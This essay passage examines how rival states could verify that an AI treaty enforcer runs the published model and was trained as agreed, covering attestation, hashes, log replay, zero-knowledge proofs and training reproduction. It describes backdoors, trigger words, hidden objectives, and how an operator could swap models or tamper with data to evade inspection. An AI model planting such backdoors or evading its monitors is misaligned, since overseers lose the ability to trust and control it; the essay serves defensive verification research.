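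People can sometimes estimate the number of undiscovered faults by comparing two independent inspections. Suppose one inspector finds 20 faults and another finds 15, and 10 faults are on both lists. The second inspector found half of the first one's faults, so she may have found about half of all faults. That suggests a total of about 30. Together they found 25, so about 5 remain.

This estimate assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. If some faults are hard for everyone to find, both inspectors will miss them and the estimate will be too low. In the Alcotest, for example, neither independent expert noticed the fuel-cell adjustment, even though the program was far easier to read than a neural network.

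The problem is worse when everyone has the same suspicions. Researchers tested Chinese models on Tibet and Taiwan because they expected to find something there. CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate, and suggests that other models may react similarly to their own trigger words. Its prompts included Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but nobody knows which nonpolitical words also make R1's code less secure.

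## Evidence about training and about the running system

Studying an enforcer's published weights helps outsiders only if the operator runs those weights with the published software around them. A state could study the published model for a year and then face a different one when it mattered. The weights also contain no record of how the builders produced them, and that process is the night-watchman essay's proposed source of assurance.

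### One set of weights, several enforcers

Suppose an enforcer learns that forty trucks from one state have crossed into another, whose government has not commented. With the published setup, it warns the first state's government. The operator could change this without altering the published file of weights:

| What the operator changes | Example | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A new sentence says that exercises announced two days ahead are lawful | Finds an announcement and does nothing |
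| Tools | The operator disconnects the archive of satellite pictures | Can't see that the trucks left an army base, and treats them as a relief convoy |
| Memory | Notes saved from earlier cases describe this state's convoys as harmless | Closes the case without checking |
| Later update | The operator adds an adapter of extra weights | Follows whatever the adapter's training taught it |

Inspectors therefore have to check the whole running system. Its memory is especially hard to check because it changes with every case, so the operator would have to log it continually.

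### X's recommendation system

The social network X shows that a system can be published and still be far from identified. X, then called Twitter, first published part of the code for its "For You" feed in 2023. In the current design, a network predicts how likely a user is to repost a post, reply to it, block its author and so on. A program multiplies each probability by a number that X has chosen and adds up the results to get the post's score.

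In 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X left these multipliers out of its January 2026 release "for security reasons". They can matter as much as the network does. Suppose the network makes these predictions for two posts:

| | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts as 1 repost | Score if a reply counts as 27 reposts |
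|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.07 | 0.85 |

The network is the same in both cases, but changing one multiplier puts post B first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms change these multipliers frequently, so published values go out of date.

The January release also lacked the trained network. In May, X (2026) added one that outsiders could run, but described it as a "mini" model, with only two transformer layers. Presumably a larger one ranks the posts that users see. X published far more code in August, and ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers had trained and run the scoring system themselves. This is good evidence that the code works, but it doesn't show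 that X's servers run the same model. To prevent abuse, X also held back the system that predicts whether a post breaks the rules (ETV Bharat's *X ने खोला अपना एल्गोरिदम* (2026)).

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, invited Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, to help with the release. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Tang writes that publishing the running weights alone could help fraudsters and "would not even pin which system was released". AI companies have the same problem, because a model can change from day to day under the same name.

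In July, Musk promised to publish all of X's code and invite outside reviewers to confirm that it matched what X's servers run (The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026)). There seem to be no reports that anyone has done this check.

### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. Hashing a model with 32 billion weights takes a few minutes on an ordinary computer.

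A builder that wants to keep the weights secret for now can also commit to them by publishing their hash. When it later releases the weights, anyone can hash them and confirm that the builder hasn't swapped the file. Tang suggests that developers include a hash in the name of every model they deploy and leave a copy of the model with a third party, which would release it on conditions fixed in advance.

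But an operator who publishes the right hash can still load the wrong file. Inspectors need evidence from the machines.

### Hardware attestation

Some chips can produce signed evidence of what they have loaded. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, and a check goes roughly like this:

1. The inspector sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip and its trusted software hash the programs and weights they have loaded.
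3. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its secret key.
4. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hashes with the published ones.

The random number prevents the operator from sending back an old answer. The chip runs the model in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which the operator can't normally look into or alter. Nvidia already sells AI chips with this feature, and using it usually slows a large language model by only a few percent.

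Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) recommends these environments to ensure that the model a state tests is the one its rival uses. It warns that current chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the report, repeats the warning in its 2026 *Summary* and explains that an attacker could extract a chip's key and use it to fake the chip's location. The same key could be used to sign a false hash. The treaty powers would also have to trust the manufacturer, and China might not accept an American chip company's word about a system that could disarm it.

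### Running logged decisions again

Inspectors can avoid relying on the operator's chips by rerunning some of the decisions on their own. The operator logs each decision's output and all its inputs, including the system prompt, the memory and any random numbers. It immediately gives inspectors a hash of each entry so that it can't rewrite the log later. The inspectors then pick entries at random, run the published system on the same inputs and compare the outputs.

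If 3,000 random checks find no mismatch, the 3/n rule limits the share of false entries to 0.1%. That is reassuring only if the operator would need to cheat often. If the operator uses a different model for one decision in a million, the one about its own invasion, the 3,000 checks have a 0.3% chance of including that decision.

Inspectors can do much better by choosing which decisions to check. If the enforcer let an army through for no apparent reason, they could rerun every decision about that border, and they would probably find a mismatch if the operator had substituted another model. The proof would come too late for the invaded state, but an operator who expected such a check might not attempt the substitution.

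Checking 3,000 decisions in a million would require only about 0.3% more computation. Finding a place to do it would be harder, because the inputs might include secret intelligence. Scher and Thiergart discuss repeating computations to detect forbidden training runs, and call the mutually trusted infrastructure this would need "a tall order". The software must also do its arithmetic in the same order each time, or rounding may change the output, but software that does this already exists. Inspectors would also have to monitor everything entering and leaving the data centre to be sure that the log was complete.

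### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the weights. It relies on the fact that checking a calculation can be much cheaper than doing it. For example, most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If the operator claims that A × B = C, the inspector can pick a random column of numbers r and test whether

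A × (B × r) = C × r

For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, calculating A × B the usual way takes a billion multiplications, while this test takes three million. If C is wrong, the test almost always detects the error. Proof systems build on checks like this and use cryptography to hide the numbers. The operator commits to the weights in advance, then proves that every step from input to output was calculated from them.

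Producing the proof takes far longer than running the model. zkLLM, a system that academic researchers published in 2024, took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, a pass that a modern chip can run in about a second. Newer systems are probably faster, but such proofs are still far from routine use on the largest models.

Tang suggests using proofs before a model's weights become public. Once an enforcer's weights are public, a state that has the inputs can run the model itself. Proofs would still be useful if the inputs included spy-satellite pictures that their owner wouldn't share, or if only a few inspectors could see the weights.

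None of these methods shows that the inputs are true. An operator could run the right model and give it a false report from the border.

| Method | What it can establish | Cost | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Two files are identical | Almost nothing | Routine |
| Hardware attestation | A chip has loaded the published system | Usually a few percent of speed | On sale, but perhaps not secure against states |
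| Repeating logged decisions | The published system produced the outputs checked | Proportional to the number of checks | Possible in principle, but rival powers have no data centre they both trust |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model produced one output | Far more computing than running the model | Research demonstrations on large models |

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need purpose-built hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified. They are more pessimistic about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, partly because armies won't let rivals inspect such devices. An enforcer that ran partly on drones would be harder to verify than one confined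 to a data centre, though drones owned jointly by the treaty powers would be less sensitive than national ones.

### Records of training

Even if the published and running systems matched perfectly, that wouldn't show that the builders had trained the enforcer on the agreed mandate. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests a conventional treaty under which each side can verify the other's training procedures, as a fallback for a world that doesn't fully trust AI systems. It also says the night watchman might have to oversee rival ASIs' training extensively, so even a superhuman inspector might want more than the finished weights.

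With the training data, inspectors could search for what they fear, such as incident reports in which an odd phrase precedes a decision to stand aside. They could also count the reports that involve a country with two governments. The 2025 auditing game suggested that such data can greatly help in finding a hidden objective. The training code would show how the graders' scores changed the weights and in what order the network received its examples.

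Intermediate checkpoints would help inspectors find when a behaviour began. Suppose the builders saved 1,000 checkpoints, and the finished enforcer ignores invasions by one state although the earliest checkpoint did not. Inspectors first test the checkpoint halfway through. If it already ignores those invasions, they search the first half, and otherwise the second. By repeating this, they can narrow the change to the interval between two neighbouring checkpoints in about ten tests, and then study the data used in that interval.

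Outsiders can already do some of this work on fully open models. They can search the training data of Ai2's Olmo 3 for test questions that the model might have memorised, which would make its test scores misleading. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word. But a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need over 30,000 years to get through Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, so inspectors would have to rely on software, which could miss harmful examples that looked innocent.

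The records might also be false. A builder who planted a backdoor could delete the incriminating documents from the data before publishing it. Outsiders could catch this by repeating the training and checking whether they got the same weights.

### Can outsiders repeat a training run?

Even with the same data and code, two training runs can produce different weights because computers round numbers. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits can get two answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Training splits long sums among thousands of chips, and unless the software fixes the order of addition, tiny differences arise and grow as training continues.

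Training can be repeated exactly with suitable software and hardware. Google reported in 2022 that it could restart the training of PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, from any checkpoint and get identical results. But outsiders couldn't confirm this, because Google kept the weights and data private. Nobody seems to have reproduced a large model's exact weights from published materials alone.

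The cost would be manageable for a state. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so one pass of the larger Olmo 3 model through its data would take

6 × 32 billion × 5.9 trillion ≈ 10²⁴ operations

or about 800,000 hours on one of Nvidia's H100 chips. Renting that much time might cost around $2 million. A superhuman enforcer could cost thousands of times as much to train, and its rivals might not have enough chips to repeat the work.

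Inspectors could repeat just part of the training, starting from published checkpoints. This would work well against a builder who had tampered throughout training, but a backdoor might need only a few hundred documents. If training were divided into 1,000 segments and those documents all fell in one, repeating ten randomly chosen segments would give a 1% chance of catching the tampering. For a 95% chance, inspectors would have to repeat 950. If their hardware couldn't reproduce the weights exactly, they would also have to allow for small differences, and a builder might hide a change within that allowance.

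If someone repeated the training and got the published weights, that would prove that the published data and code produce them. But if the builder had left the harmful documents in the data, repeating the training would reproduce the backdoor too.

### Observers and embedded evaluators

Observers present during training can collect evidence that is very hard to reconstruct afterwards. They could hash each batch of data as it goes in, watch for secret further training, and follow the finished weights to the machines that will run them. They could also interview staff. Scher and Thiergart think that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective and could verify a wide range of claims, including some about how developers work.

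The observers' job would probably be easier if the powers built the enforcer together. Harack and colleagues think agreements to pool resources can be verified even today, because shared institutions tend to give their members enough information to see how those resources are used. They cite the European Coal and Steel Community as a precedent that involved its members' core interests.

AI companies have recently promised something similar on a smaller scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to let third-party evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). By early October, neither company appeared to have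 announced that any evaluators had started work under these promises.

If they do start, they could give treaty negotiators practical experience, particularly if they can watch training and report problems without the company's approval. But Anthropic and OpenAI made these promises voluntarily, and a rival power would want its own inspectors.

### From a verified system to a novel case

Suppose every power knew exactly which enforcer was running and how the builders had made it. Networks A and B, the toy enforcers that gave different answers about a split country because their starting weights differed, could both pass inspection. A complete record would let inspectors reproduce either network, but they could approve the process without having settled which network they wanted.

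To predict how a real enforcer would decide such a case, the inspectors would need either a much better theory of how training shapes behaviour or a test that happened to include that case. Scher and Thiergart caution that, because the science of evaluation is immature, states may be unable to verify many important properties of AI systems even after solving the problems of security and model identity. MIRI adds that, as of 2026, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

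The training method might also stop working as systems improve. Scher and Thiergart think that with a few years of research, developers could probably get current AI systems to follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate treaties, but that this may be extremely difficult for future systems. If so, the powers could have excellent evidence that the builders followed the agreed procedure but little reason to expect it to produce the enforcer they wanted.
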